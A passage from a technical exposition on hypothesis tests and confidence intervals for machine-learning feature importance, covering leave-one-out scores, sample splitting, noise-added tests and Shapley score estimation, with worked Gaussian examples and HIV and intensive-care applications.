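For accuracy, a case's contribution before subtracting $\psi$ is 1 if only the full model classifies it correctly, −1 if only the reduced model does, and 0 otherwise. If 6% of cases contribute 1 and 4% contribute −1, the score is 0.02 and the variance per case is $0.06 + 0.04 - 0.02^2 = 0.0996$. For AUC, a positive case's contribution depends on how many negative cases it outranks under each model, and a negative case's contribution depends on how many positive cases outrank it under each model.

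A bootstrap, which recomputes the score on many resamples of the cases, can replace the formula. Williamson and colleagues keep the fitted models fixed, which greatly reduces computation, and get similar results.

### A worked example

Suppose the outcome and features are jointly normal, $Y$ has variance 1, the full R-squared is 0.30, the reduced R-squared is 0.27, and $n$ is 2,000. Then $Y$, measured from its mean, is a sum of three independent normal parts:

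$$Y = M + D + \varepsilon, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(M) = 0.27,\quad \mathrm{Var}(D) = 0.03,\quad \mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon) = 0.70$$

Here $M$ is what the other features predict, $D$ is what feature $j$ adds, and $\varepsilon$ is noise that no feature predicts. The full model's error is $\varepsilon$ and the reduced model's error is $D + \varepsilon$, so the feature reduces the squared error by

$$G = (D + \varepsilon)^2 - \varepsilon^2 = 2D\varepsilon + D^2$$

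and the influence function is $\varphi = G - 0.03\,Y^2$. Its variance has three pieces. The square of a normal variable with mean 0 and variance $v$ has variance $2v^2$, and the two terms of $G$ are uncorrelated, so

$$\mathrm{Var}(G) = 4(0.03)(0.70) + 2(0.03)^2 = 0.0858, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(0.03\,Y^2) = 0.03^2 \times 2 = 0.0018$$

Expanding $Y^2$ gives $2D\varepsilon + D^2$ plus terms that are uncorrelated with $G$, so the covariance of $G$ and $Y^2$ is also 0.0858. Therefore

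$$\mathrm{Var}(\varphi) = 0.0858 + 0.0018 - 2(0.03)(0.0858) \approx 0.0825$$

The standard error is $\sqrt{0.0825/2000} \approx 0.0064$. If the estimate is 0.030, z is $0.030/0.0064 \approx 4.7$, and the 95% interval is $0.030 \pm 0.0126$, or about 0.017 to 0.043.

Almost all the variance comes from the term $2D\varepsilon$. Including the feature moves each prediction by $D$, which reduces the error if the noise has the same sign as $D$ and usually increases it otherwise. The reduced model is closer to the truth in about 47% of cases, even though there is strong evidence that the feature matters.

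By the same formulas, each R-squared alone has a standard error of about 0.017, nearly three times that of the difference. The difference varies less because both models are evaluated on the same 2,000 cases, so a batch that is unusually hard to predict lowers both R-squareds.

The leading term, $4 \times 0.03 \times 0.70$, is proportional to the score, so the standard error shrinks toward zero as the true score does, and the interval is unreliable when the true score is exactly zero.

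This calculation leaves out the errors of the fitted models. If the full model's typical error is 0.12 and the reduced model's is 0.10, their R-squareds are too low by 0.0144 and 0.0100, and the estimate will center on 0.0256 instead of 0.030. That bias is about two-thirds of a standard error and cannot be detected from the interval. Equal errors would have canceled, so it helps to tune the reduced model as carefully as the full one.

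### Repeated train-test splits

*Targeted Learning for Variable Importance* (2024) divides the methods for measuring uncertainty in importance scores into two main groups, those that use influence functions and those that resample the data. Resampling suits questions about a learning algorithm, such as whether the bike-rental company's monthly retrained forecast needs humidity readings. The analyst randomly splits the cases, say 90% for training and 10% for testing, fits both models on the training set, records the difference in test error, and repeats this with new random splits. The estimate is the average difference over the $J$ splits.

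A plain t-test would use $S/\sqrt J$ as the standard error, where $S$ is the standard deviation of the $J$ differences. This treats the splits as independent, but they all reuse the same data. With a 9:1 train-test ratio, any two training sets share about 90% of their cases, and the test sets overlap too. An analyst could make $S/\sqrt J$ as small as desired by running more splits, without collecting new cases.

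Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, derive a correction. If any two splits have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average equals the expected value of $S^2$ multiplied by $1/J + \rho/(1-\rho)$, whereas the plain t-test multiplies $S^2$ by only $1/J$. No one knows $\rho$, so they approximate it by supposing that a model's error on a test case depends on the size of the training set but not on which cases are in it. Then splits are correlated only because their test sets overlap, and $\rho$ is the test share of the data, $n_{\text{test}}/(n_{\text{train}} + n_{\text{test}})$. This gives

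$$\text{standard error} = S\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{J} + \frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}}$$

The analyst divides the average difference by the corrected standard error and compares the result with a t-distribution with $J - 1$ degrees of freedom, where $J$ is the number of splits. With 25 splits and a 9:1 ratio of training to test data, the multiplier on the standard deviation of the differences is $\sqrt{0.04 + 0.111} = 0.389$ instead of $\sqrt{0.04} = 0.2$, so the standard error is about 1.9 times as large as without the correction.

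The Gaussian example shows what the correction achieves. With 2,000 cases and 200 in each test set, and with models close enough to the best predictors that training noise is negligible, $S$ is about 0.019:

| Splits | Plain standard error | Corrected standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0061 | 0.0089 |
| 15 | 0.0050 | 0.0081 |
| 25 | 0.0039 | 0.0075 |
| 100 | 0.0019 | 0.0067 |

As the number of splits grows, the corrected standard error approaches 0.0064, the value from the influence function, while the uncorrected one goes to zero.

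The correction is still too small when the true correlation is above the approximation and too large when it is below. In their main experiment, Nadeau and Bengio drew 500 samples of 300 cases from a letter-recognition data set and compared a classification tree with a nearest-neighbor rule. The tests were meant to reject a true null hypothesis 10% of the time. The plain test rejected far more often, while the corrected test rejected about 10% of the time or slightly less when they used nine-tenths of the data for training. Using more than 15 splits added little power.

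Current advice is similar. Burk and colleagues cite Molnar and colleagues (2023), who recommended 10 to 15 splits for permutation importance, and Schulz-Kümpel, Fischer and colleagues (2024), who recommended 25 splits with 90% of the data for training. The 2024 paper, *Constructing Confidence Intervals for "the" Generalization Error*, benchmarked 13 interval methods on 19 prediction problems, but it studied the error of one model, not the difference between two. Burk and colleagues note that nobody has specifically investigated the correction for leave-one-out scores. Using 25 splits is a reasonable default if computing resources allow, but the resulting p-values are approximate.

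Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues also explain when the choice of target matters in practice. The error of one particular model and the average error of the algorithm that produced it are nearly the same if the model's excess error shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt n$. The influence-function interval requires the same rate, so when it holds for both models, the algorithm's average leave-one-out score is also close to the population score. When it fails, as it often does for random forests with many features, the two approaches will probably give different answers. The corrected t-test is then the better choice for a question about the algorithm, and neither interval is reliable for a question about the population.

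### Testing two fitted models case by case

Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2016), in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*, who introduced the name LOCO, proposed a cheaper test that needs only one split. The analyst fits the full and reduced models on one half of the data. For each case in the other half, the analyst computes how much larger the reduced model's absolute error is:

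$$\Delta_i = |Y_i - \hat f_{-j}(X_i)| - |Y_i - \hat f(X_i)|$$

The next step is to test whether the $\Delta_i$ tend to be positive. One option is to divide their mean by its standard error and compare the result to the standard normal distribution. Another is to test whether their median is above zero. The sign test does this by counting how many of the $\Delta_i$ are positive, and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test also uses the ranks of their sizes. Both median tests give valid p-values at any sample size. The sign test assumes only that the $\Delta_i$ have a continuous distribution, while the Wilcoxon test also requires it to be symmetric. *Bootstrapping and Sample Splitting For High-Dimensional, Assumption-Free Inference* (2016) finds that inference about the median needs weaker assumptions than inference about the mean.

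Lei and colleagues tried the test on 200 simulated cases with 500 features, only five of which mattered. The lasso, a regression method that sets most coefficients to zero, selected 17 features on the first half of the data, including all five that mattered. On the second half, the Wilcoxon intervals were well above zero for those five features and around zero for the other 12.

The median can miss a feature that matters a lot for a few people. If 2% of patients carry a gene variant that completely changes their prognosis, the median gain from including it could be about zero. The sign test also ignores the size of each gain. In the Gaussian example, if both models were perfect and the second half had 1,000 cases, a test of the mean gain in squared error would give an average z of about 3.2, compared with about 2.1 for the sign test.

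A more serious limitation, which Lei and colleagues acknowledge, is that the result applies only to the two fitted models. Burk and colleagues demonstrated their software on 5,000 simulated cases where the outcome is $2x_1 + x_3$ plus noise, so $x_4$ is irrelevant and $x_2$ adds nothing once $x_1$ is known. They fitted random forests and ran the Wilcoxon test on squared errors. After correction for testing four features, the p-value was still about $2 \times 10^{-8}$ for $x_2$ and $2 \times 10^{-33}$ for $x_4$.

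The forests without these features really did predict slightly worse, but probably not because the features carry information. At each split, this forest software by default considers a random subset of the features, whose size is the square root of the number of features, rounded down. It therefore considers two features per split when there are four, but only one when there are three. Dropping any of the four features, even pure noise, changes how the forest is built. Tuning the reduced model separately would help guard against this.

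## Testing a leave-one-out score when the true value may be zero

The standard error from the last section works when a feature has some importance, but fails when the true value is exactly zero. To test whether a feature has any importance, we need to know how the score behaves in that case.

### Why the z-test breaks at zero

If a feature is useless, the best predictor without it is the same function as the best predictor with it, so $\mu_{-j}(X) = \mu(X)$ for every case. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) gives the influence function, before dividing by the outcome's variance, as

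$$2(Y - \mu)(\mu - \mu_{-j}) + (\mu - \mu_{-j})^2 - \psi$$

The first two terms contain the gap between the predictors, and $\psi$ is the average squared gap. When the gap is zero, the whole expression is zero, and so is the theoretical standard error.

Fitted models never coincide exactly, so software will still print a standard error. Suppose the reduced model's prediction for a case is off by $a$, the full model's is off by $b$, and the noise in the outcome is $\varepsilon$. For a useless feature, the difference in squared error is

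$$(\varepsilon - a)^2 - (\varepsilon - b)^2 = 2\varepsilon(b - a) + a^2 - b^2$$

The term $2\varepsilon(b-a)$ averages to zero but causes scatter. The rest is bias, and *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) shows that the expected score is the reduced model's average squared error minus the full model's.

When the true value is not zero, this bias is harmless if the models are good enough (see the last section). When it is zero, the standard error also depends on the models' errors. If their typical error is $r$, the bias is of order $r^2$ and the standard error is of order $r/\sqrt n$, so their ratio is of order $r\sqrt n$. For this ratio to vanish, $r$ would have to shrink faster than $1/\sqrt n$, which even a regression of the correct form doesn't achieve.

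For example, suppose there are 2,000 held-out cases with a noise variance of 0.70, and the two models' errors are independent, typically 0.12 for the reduced model and 0.10 for the full model. The bias is 0.0044 and the standard error is 0.0059, so z centers on 0.75 and a 5% test rejects about 19% of the time. With 32,000 cases and errors half as large, z centers on 1.5 and the test rejects about 44% of the time. If the full model has the larger error instead, the test rejects less than 1% of the time. Williamson and colleagues warn that, depending on the fitting procedure, the type I error rate can be out of control or tend to zero.

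In simple parametric models, statisticians can derive the score's distribution when the true value is zero. Verdinelli and Wasserman note that with enough smoothness, the score then shrinks like $1/n$ and is typically distributed as a combination of chi-squared variables. Williamson and colleagues don't expect this to carry over to flexible models, whose fitting errors shrink too slowly. An analyst also can't first decide whether the score is near zero and then pick a formula, because the distribution changes gradually as the true value approaches zero.

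Zero is also the smallest possible value of the true score, so the tests below are one-sided and reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level when z is above 1.645.

### Sample splitting

The difference between the two R-squareds is degenerate at zero, but each R-squared on its own has an ordinary standard error. Williamson and colleagues therefore estimate the two on separate cases:

1. Randomly divide the data into an even number of folds, say ten.
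2. For each odd-numbered fold, fit the full model on the other nine folds and measure its predictiveness on this one.
3. For each even-numbered fold, do the same with the reduced model.
4. Average the five results for each model to get $\hat V$ and $\hat V_{-j}$, and estimate the variances $\hat\eta^2$ and $\hat\eta_{-j}^2$ of their influence functions.
5. Compute

$$t = \frac{\hat V - \hat V_{-j}}{\sqrt{\hat\eta^2/n_1 + \hat\eta_{-j}^2/n_2}}$$

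where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of cases used to evaluate each model. The p-value is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $t$.

The training sets may overlap, but the evaluation cases must be separate. Cross-fitting is still necessary because sample splitting only keeps the standard error from collapsing.

The price is high. For R-squared, the influence function of $\hat V$ is

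$$\frac{(1 - V)(Y - E[Y])^2 - (Y - \mu(X))^2}{\sigma^2}$$

and for jointly normal data its variance is $4V(1-V)^2$. In the last section's Gaussian example, where the feature raised R-squared from 0.27 to 0.30 with 2,000 cases, the variances are 0.576 and 0.588. Each model gets 1,000 evaluation cases, so the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.588}{1000} + \frac{0.576}{1000}} \approx 0.034$$

With the split test, an estimate of 0.030 has a z of 0.88 and a p-value of 0.19, compared with a z of 4.7 for the paired test. If the relationship were known to be linear, the usual t-test on the feature's coefficient would give a t-statistic of about 9.3. The split test needs about 7,000 cases for an estimate of 0.030 to be just significant, and about 16,000 for an 80% chance of detecting a true score of that size.

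Splitting adds noise because the two models are scored on different cases, so differences in case difficulty no longer cancel. About 96% of the split estimate's variance comes from randomly assigning cases to the two models, so rerunning the test on the same data with a new random seed typically moves z by about 1. Two analysts with the same data could easily reach opposite conclusions. Averaging the estimate over every possible split would remove this noise, but it would also reproduce the paired score and its original problem.

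Sample splitting also fails if the features collectively predict nothing, because $4V(1-V)^2$ is zero when $V$ is zero.

Williamson and colleagues checked the test by adding two useless features to the simulation described in the last section, with the same sample sizes of 100 to 4,000. The test rejected a true null about 5% of the time with cross-fitting and too often without it. For random forests, the rejection rate was also far too high when a cross-fitted score was paired with a standard error that was not cross-fitted. The type I error rate stayed under control with 50 to 200 features.

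Power was high at every sample size, but the important feature in the simulation added 0.236 to accuracy. A score that large gives an average z of about 3 with only 100 cases. The simulation is good evidence that the test is valid, but it provides little evidence about the test's power for a feature that adds 0.03.

### Adding noise to the losses

Instead of separating the evaluation cases, Dai, Shen and Pan (2021), in *Significance Tests of Feature Relevance for a Black-Box Learner*, keep the pairing and add random noise so that the standard error can't collapse. They fit both models on one part of the data. For each of the $m$ cases in the other part, they compute

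$$\Delta_i = \text{loss}_i(\text{reduced}) - \text{loss}_i(\text{full}) + \rho Z_i$$

where $Z_i$ is a fresh draw from a standard normal distribution and $\rho$ sets the amount of noise. The test statistic is the mean of the $\Delta_i$ divided by its standard error. For a useless feature, the variance per case now approaches $\rho^2$ instead of zero, so the bias becomes negligible if it shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt m$.

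The test's performance depends heavily on $\rho$, as the table below shows for 1,000 evaluation cases. Power is for the feature in the Gaussian example, assuming perfect models. The type I error rate is for a useless feature, assuming the models' typical errors are 0.12 and 0.10.

| Noise $\rho$ | Power | Type I error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94% | 13% |
| 0.1 | 92% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 8% |
| 1 | 23% | 7% |

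Adding a little noise has almost no effect on power or on the bias. Adding enough to mask the bias also masks most of the signal, reducing power to about what sample splitting achieves with 2,000 cases.

Dai and colleagues offer two ways to set up the test. The first makes the evaluation set very small relative to the training set, so that the bias is negligible. With 100,000 cases, it trains on 98,336 and evaluates on 1,664. They acknowledge that this is conservative. The second tries several noise levels and split ratios on data with the tested features shuffled, and picks the smallest values that keep the estimated type I error rate at or below 5%. Shuffling makes the null true, but it also breaks the tested features' correlation with the others, so the tuning data can differ meaningfully from the real data.

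They also propose a version without noise that evaluates the two models on separate halves of the evaluation set, much like sample splitting. In one simulation, they fitted neural networks to data with 100 features and tested three useless ones at the 5% level, using $\rho = 1$:

| Total cases | Type I error, no noise | Type I error, noise added | Type I error, second split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 8.3% | 5.7% | 4.8% |
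| 6,000 | 10.9% | 5.3% | 5.1% |
| 10,000 | 19.3% | 6.1% | 4.7% |

Without noise, the error rate rises with the sample size, as expected from the algebra above.

The result depends on the random noise and the random split, so Dai and colleagues repeat the split several times and combine the p-values. One rule takes the $q$-th smallest of $U$ p-values and multiplies it by $U/q$, with $q$ chosen in advance. Suppose five splits give 0.004, 0.012, 0.030, 0.080 and 0.300. With $q = 3$, the combined p-value is $0.030 \times 5/3 = 0.05$. Hommel's rule instead takes the smallest result over all values of $q$, here $5 \times 0.004 = 0.020$, and multiplies it by $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 \approx 2.28$ to correct for searching over $q$, which gives 0.046.

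Combining helped in most of their simulations. The next table shows the power to detect a group made up mostly of useless features, their hardest case, with tuned noise and 100 simulated data sets per entry:

| Total cases | One split with noise | Second split | One split with noise, five repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 25% | 11% | 26% |
| 6,000 | 61% | 18% | 86% |
| 10,000 | 89% | 19% | 100% |

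However, repeating the split can't remove a bias that every split shares. When the fitted network was too small for the true function, the type I error rate was 6.7% with one split and 14% with five splits combined.

An analysis of 11,709 photographs of faces shows why it is useful to test groups of features. It tested whether a network got worse at recognizing the expression when parts of each face were blanked out. Because the network can use one eye when the other is hidden, the p-value from a single noisy split was 0.16 for the left eye and 0.36 for the right eye, but 0.006 for both eyes together.

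### Widening the interval

Verdinelli and Wasserman think adding noise is unnecessary. They compute the ordinary interval and extend it on each side by $s/\sqrt n$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the outcome. They first proposed this widening in *Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021). A feature is significant if the widened interval lies entirely above zero.

In the Gaussian example, $s$ is 1, so the extra margin is $1/\sqrt{2000} = 0.022$. The 95% interval widens from (0.017, 0.043) to (−0.005, 0.065), and the feature just misses significance. With a one-sided test, an estimate of 0.030 would be significant with about 2,400 cases, roughly a third of what sample splitting needs. The result also doesn't depend on a random seed.

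The test isn't calibrated, though. The extra margin is much larger than the scatter of a useless feature's score, so the type I error rate is close to zero instead of 5%, and the test gives no exact p-value.

The effect of the margin also depends on the outcome's units, because Verdinelli and Wasserman's score is in squared units while $s$ is in the original units. Recording body weight in grams instead of kilograms multiplies the score by a million but the margin by only a thousand, so a feature could become significant just because the units changed. Standardizing the outcome first is safer, although they say the method is quite insensitive to the constant.

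They describe all three repairs as ad hoc and basically the same, because each adds uncertainty of order $1/\sqrt n$ where the score's real uncertainty is much smaller. They knew of no interval that is valid everywhere and shrinks at the faster rate near zero.

### Testing against a threshold

A common objection to testing for zero importance is that hardly any feature has a true score of exactly zero, so with enough data nearly every feature becomes significant. For example, if a health insurer has 10 million records and a feature has a true score of 0.001, meaning it explains a tenth of a percent of the variance, even the split test would give a z of about 2.

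Williamson and colleagues let the analyst test whether the importance is at most a threshold $\beta$, the smallest value that would matter in practice. The analyst subtracts $\beta$ from the numerator of $t$ and leaves the rest of the split test unchanged. With $\beta = 0.01$, the insurer's z is about −19, and more data will make it more negative. The analyst has to choose $\beta$ based on the application, before anyone sees the scores.

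They keep the sample split even when $\beta$ is above zero, because the null hypothesis still includes zero. For a fixed positive $\beta$, this seems more cautious than necessary. If the true score is $\beta$, the influence function isn't degenerate and the paired z-test works under its usual conditions. If the true score is zero, the paired estimate will be near zero with a tiny standard error, so the test will almost never reject. In the Gaussian example, the paired test against 0.01 gives a z of $(0.030 - 0.010)/0.0064 \approx 3.1$, while the split test gives 0.59. The paired test is only safe if $\beta$ is well above the bias from the models' errors, which was 0.0044 in the earlier example. When it is, testing against $\beta$ answers a more useful question than testing against zero and recovers most of the power lost to splitting.

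### An HIV antibody

Williamson and colleagues applied the split test to VRC01, an antibody that neutralizes many strains of HIV-1. Two placebo-controlled trials had tested whether it prevents infection. Researchers wanted to know which features of the virus's proteins affect how well it works, but they had thousands of candidates and needed a shorter list. Williamson's team used laboratory data on 611 viruses to predict which ones a low concentration of the antibody could neutralize, and tested 13 groups of protein features.

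In the main analysis, the reduced model used only the geographic region of the infected person, and the full model added one group of features, so the score is closer to keep-one-in than leave-one-out. For AUC, five groups had p-values between $7 \times 10^{-9}$ and $8 \times 10^{-6}$, far below the cutoff of 0.0038 (0.05 divided by the 13 tests). The sites where the virus binds to human cells ranked first, and the sites where the antibody binds ranked second. The top ranking matched earlier experiments in which mutations at the cell-binding sites changed the virus's sensitivity to the antibody.

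In the supplement's leave-one-out version, only the antibody's binding sites passed for AUC, with a p-value of 0.0006, and no group passed for accuracy. The supplement also used a slightly different outcome, so the two analyses aren't perfectly comparable, but we should expect a drop from five groups to one because some of the groups carry overlapping information. For example, one group consists of sites that vary together with the antibody's binding sites.

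Low power probably contributed too. Each model had only about 305 viruses for evaluation. If about half of the viruses were sensitive and both models had an AUC near 0.8, a group would have to add roughly 0.1 to the AUC to pass the cutoff. Some of the 12 groups that failed could easily matter. Williamson and colleagues recommend analyzing all the feature sets in the trial data, at least as secondary analyses, and call for a more powerful test.

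### Tests that avoid the loss of power

One way to avoid the degeneracy is to test correlations instead of a squared quantity. If a feature is useless, the reduced model's error, $Y - \mu_{-j}(X)$, is uncorrelated with every function of the features. An analyst can take a large collection of functions that involve the feature, estimate each one's correlation with the error, and use the largest as the test statistic. Each estimate has ordinary sampling variation even when the true correlation is zero. *Nonparametric inference on non-negative dissimilarity measures* (2023) develops this idea for a broad class of non-negative measures and proves that the maximum has a tractable distribution under the null.

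The potential gain is large. In the Gaussian example, the right function would give a z of about 9, while correcting for having tried 1,000 functions would raise the cutoff only to about 4. But the collection has to include a function close to the feature's real effect. Morzywołek and colleagues use a kernel to cover a very rich collection at once, as a later section explains.

Recent work from Reyero Lobo's group replaces the feature with random substitutes instead of refitting the model without it, so the score no longer relies on the errors of two separately trained models cancelling. Their paper *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* shows that, in linear settings, the bias of this method for a useless feature shrinks quadratically, while the leave-one-out bias shrinks only linearly.

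*Semi-knockoffs* (Reyero Lobo, Thirion and Neuvial, 2026) drops the train-test split. It compares one model's losses under two substitutes for the feature, one generated from the other features and one from the other features plus the outcome. If the feature is conditionally independent of the outcome, the two substitutes have the same distribution, so each difference in loss is distributed symmetrically around zero. A sign test or Wilcoxon test needs only that symmetry, not a standard error. The p-values are valid at any sample size if the analyst knows the two regressions that generate the substitutes. In practice, the analyst has to estimate them, so the guarantee is approximate.

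*Variable Importance Identification Through Lazy Training for Binary Classification* (Singh, Pennella and colleagues, 2026) builds on the framework of Williamson and colleagues but avoids retraining a neural network for every feature. Instead, it fits a penalized logistic regression to features derived from the network. This reduces the computation needed to test many features but does not by itself fix the degeneracy at zero.

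## Testing Shapley scores

Computing exact Shapley scores for the 37 features in the intensive-care data described earlier would mean fitting a separate model for each of the $2^{37}$ subsets of features, about 137 billion. At one second per model, this would take more than 4,000 years. Williamson and Feng instead fit models for a random sample of subsets, and their method gives every feature a score and a standard error at once.

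### Shapley scores as a regression

Their estimator uses the fact that Shapley scores solve a weighted regression. Treat each subset of features as one data point, with its predictiveness $V(S)$ as the outcome. The Shapley scores are the numbers $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_p$ whose sums over each subset come closest to that subset's gain in predictiveness. They minimize

$$\sum_{S} w(S)\Big[V(S) - V(\emptyset) - \sum_{j \in S}\phi_j\Big]^2, \qquad w(S) = \binom{p-2}{|S|-1}^{-1}$$

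over all subsets except the empty and full ones, subject to the scores adding up to $V(N) - V(\emptyset)$.

For example, in the chain of features from an earlier section, $X_1$ is standard normal, and $X_2$, $X_3$ and $Y$ each equal the previous variable plus independent noise. The Shapley scores of $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$, as shares of explained variance, are 0.33, 0.83 and 1.83.

| Subset | Explained variance | Sum of Shapley scores |
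|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 1 | 0.33 |
| $X_2$ | 2 | 0.83 |
| $X_3$ | 3 | 1.83 |
| $X_1, X_2$ | 2 | 1.17 |
| $X_1, X_3$ | 3 | 2.17 |
| $X_2, X_3$ | 3 | 2.67 |

With three features, all six weights equal 1. The features carry overlapping information, so the sums are too low for every subset, but no other three scores that add up to 3 have a smaller total squared error.

The estimator has three steps:

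1. Draw $m$ subsets at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights, and add the empty and full sets.
2. Fit a model for each distinct subset and estimate its predictiveness on held-out cases, preferably with cross-fitting.
3. Solve the regression on the sampled subsets, counting each one as often as it came up, and force the scores to add up to the estimated gain of the full model over no features.

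The weights strongly favor very small and very large subsets. With 37 features, a given single-feature subset is about 4.5 billion times as likely to be drawn as a given 18-feature subset. About a quarter of all draws go to the 74 subsets that contain either one feature or all but one. The same subsets therefore recur, and the analyst needs only one model for each distinct subset.

### Two sources of error

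The estimate would be uncertain even with perfect models, because the analyst sees only some of the subsets. In the chain example, suppose a sample misses the subset $\{X_1, X_2\}$ and contains the other five equally often. The regression then gives scores of 0.125, 0.625 and 2.25, although every predictiveness value it uses is exact.

Williamson and Feng prove that in large samples this error and the error from having limited data simply add up:

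$$\text{variance of } \hat\phi_j \approx \frac{A_j}{n} + \frac{B_j}{m}$$

Here $A_j$ is the variance of the score's influence function, which is the Shapley-weighted sum of the influence functions of all the $V(S)$. $B_j$ measures the variation from drawing subsets. It depends on how far each subset's true predictiveness is from the sum of its features' scores, so it would be zero if the two were equal for every subset.

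This formula shows how many subsets are enough. Drawing more subsets can't reduce $A_j/n$, which shrinks only with more observations. If $m = \gamma n$ for a fixed $\gamma$, the variance is $(A_j + B_j/\gamma)/n$, so the estimate converges at the same rate as if the analyst had fitted all $2^p$ models. When $A_j$ and $B_j$ are equal, the standard error is 41% larger with $n$ subsets than with all the models fitted, 22% larger with $2n$, and 5% larger with $10n$. If the analyst instead kept $m$ at 500 as $n$ grew, the error from sampling subsets would not shrink.

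Verdinelli and Wasserman point out that a multiple of $n$ could still mean refitting the model thousands of times. This is one of their reasons for preferring leave-one-out scores, which need only one extra fit per feature in each fold.

The proof also assumes that the error of the model for *every* subset of features shrinks faster than $n^{-1/4}$. This is more demanding than the leave-one-out requirement, which concerns only two models. An analyst who tunes the full model and reuses its settings for a three-feature model may break the assumption without noticing.

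### Testing against zero

If a feature adds nothing to any subset, every gain in its Shapley average is zero. $A_j$ is then also zero, for the same reason that a leave-one-out score's influence function vanishes at zero. The Shapley standard error stays above zero because $B_j/m$ remains, so the analyst compares the score with a standard error that reflects only the number of subsets sampled.

When errors in the fitted models bias a useless feature's score upward, sampling more subsets produces more false positives. Suppose the bias is 0.001 and the standard error with 4,000 sampled subsets is 0.002. Ignoring any other scatter, a one-sided 5% test rejects about 13% of the time. With 100,000 subsets the standard error falls to 0.0004, the bias stays the same, and the test rejects about 80% of the time.

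Williamson and Feng use sample splitting to avoid this, as in the leave-one-out test, but they split off the predictiveness of the model with no features. From $n_1$ observations they estimate the feature's score and the null predictiveness $V(\emptyset)$, and add the two. From the other $n_2$ observations they estimate the null predictiveness again, written $\hat V'(\emptyset)$, and subtract it:

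$$T = \frac{\hat\phi_j + \hat V(\emptyset) - \hat V'(\emptyset) - \delta}{\sqrt{\hat\sigma_j^2/n_1 + 2\hat\sigma_\emptyset^2/n_2}}$$

Here $\hat\sigma_j^2/n_1$ is the estimated variance of the score, $\hat\sigma_\emptyset^2$ is the per-case variance of the null predictiveness, and $\delta$ is the largest score the analyst considers negligible, which is zero when testing for exactly zero importance. The two estimates of $V(\emptyset)$ cancel on average but not exactly, and their difference adds noise that remains even when the feature is useless.

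That noise can be larger than the scores. Suppose 20% of patients die and the measure is accuracy. A model that always predicts survival has an accuracy of 0.80, with a variance of 0.16 per case. With 4,000 patients split in half, the null terms alone contribute a standard error of $\sqrt{2 \times 0.16/2000} \approx 0.013$, so a score has to exceed about 0.021 to be significant. But Shapley scores add up to the total gain, which here is at most 0.20. Among 37 features, no more than nine could have true scores that large, even if the full model predicted perfectly. Adding features therefore tends to lower the power to detect each one.

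With other measures, the null terms contribute too little noise. A constant prediction has an R-squared of zero and an AUC of 0.5 in any sample, apart from tiny errors in estimating the mean, so $\hat\sigma_\emptyset^2$ is essentially zero. Williamson and Feng state that the test has the right type I error rate in general, but for R-squared and AUC it seems to rely on noise from the sampled subsets, much as the test of Dai and colleagues relies on noise added on purpose. In that case the analyst shouldn't draw far more subsets than observations.

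### A simulation with 200 features

Williamson and Feng tested the method on simulated data with 200 normally distributed features. Three of them directly affected the outcome through step functions. Four others had no direct effect but were each correlated with one of those three, at 0.7, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.05. The other 193 were noise. They generated 1,000 data sets at each of five sample sizes from 500 to 4,000. For each data set, they fitted boosted trees, drew $2n$ subsets, and measured predictiveness by R-squared.

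The true scores were about 0.19, 0.29 and 0.23 for the three direct features, and 0.04, 0.01, 0.01 and nearly 0 for the four correlated ones. Coverage of the 95% intervals rose to about 95% as the sample grew. The test rejected the null hypothesis about 5% of the time for the one noise feature with reported results, and almost always for the three direct features.

Power was low for the four correlated features, especially in small samples. Their Shapley null hypotheses are false, since each feature helps when its partner is missing, but a true score of 0.01 is hard to distinguish from zero. In a gene study with a moderate sample, Shapley tests may therefore flag only the strongest correlates of a relevant gene. With more data, they would flag the rest as well.

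The simulation was fairly favorable to the method, because the true outcome was a sum of one function per feature and the trees had a depth of one, so they could represent only sums of that kind. Boosted trees don't necessarily meet the $n^{-1/4}$ condition, but the mean squared error of the estimates, multiplied by $n$, leveled off as the sample grew, as the theory predicts. Williamson and Feng take this as evidence that meeting the condition approximately may be enough. The simulation is weak evidence about data with strong interactions, where a model may fit some subsets of features much worse than others.

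### Predicting death in intensive care

In the intensive-care study of 4,000 patient records, the features were the minimum, average and maximum of repeated measurements, such as heart rate, plus facts recorded at admission, such as age. Williamson and Feng measured predictive performance by AUC. They did one run with boosted trees and one with neural networks, and each took two hours because it fitted models for only 119 distinct subsets of the features. Kernel SHAP, a general-purpose way to compute SHAP values, took about 20 hours, while a specialized version for trees took a few minutes.

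A Glasgow Coma Scale feature ranked first in both runs, but it was the average for the trees and the maximum for the neural networks. The confidence intervals were quite wide, so the exact order of the features is not very reliable.

Even so, the two runs agreed on the order far more closely than the two SHAP rankings did (a Kendall's tau of 0.71 against 0.37, where 1 means identical rankings). LIME, which explains individual predictions by fitting a simple model around each one, was little more consistent than SHAP, at 0.39. SHAP and LIME also gave very different scores to the minimum, average and maximum of the same measurement, although these are highly correlated. The population scores for the three were more alike, as they should be, because the three summaries contain nearly the same information about the patient even if one fitted model uses only one of them.

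The count of 119 subsets is hard to reconcile with the published sampling rule. The algorithm draws at least as many subsets as there are observations, and 4,000 draws with the weights above would produce about 3,000 distinct subsets. A count near 119 would result if the software used the weights to choose a subset's size and then picked any subset of that size. Nearly all draws would then go to subsets with at most one feature or at least 36. Each score would be close to the average of the feature's keep-one-in and leave-one-out scores, plus a constant that makes the scores add up. This couldn't have shown up in the simulation, because most of its correlated features came in pairs, and for a pair that average equals the Shapley score. The two differ for three near-copies of a coma score. Users of the method would benefit from checking how their software draws subsets.

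### Why SAGE intervals are not tests

SAGE, a popular method by Covert and colleagues, also divides a model's predictive performance among features with Shapley weights. It uses one fitted model instead of refitting, and averages over plausible values of the missing features. The software adds features in many random orders, records each feature's gain every time, and uses the variance across orders to build an interval around the average gain.

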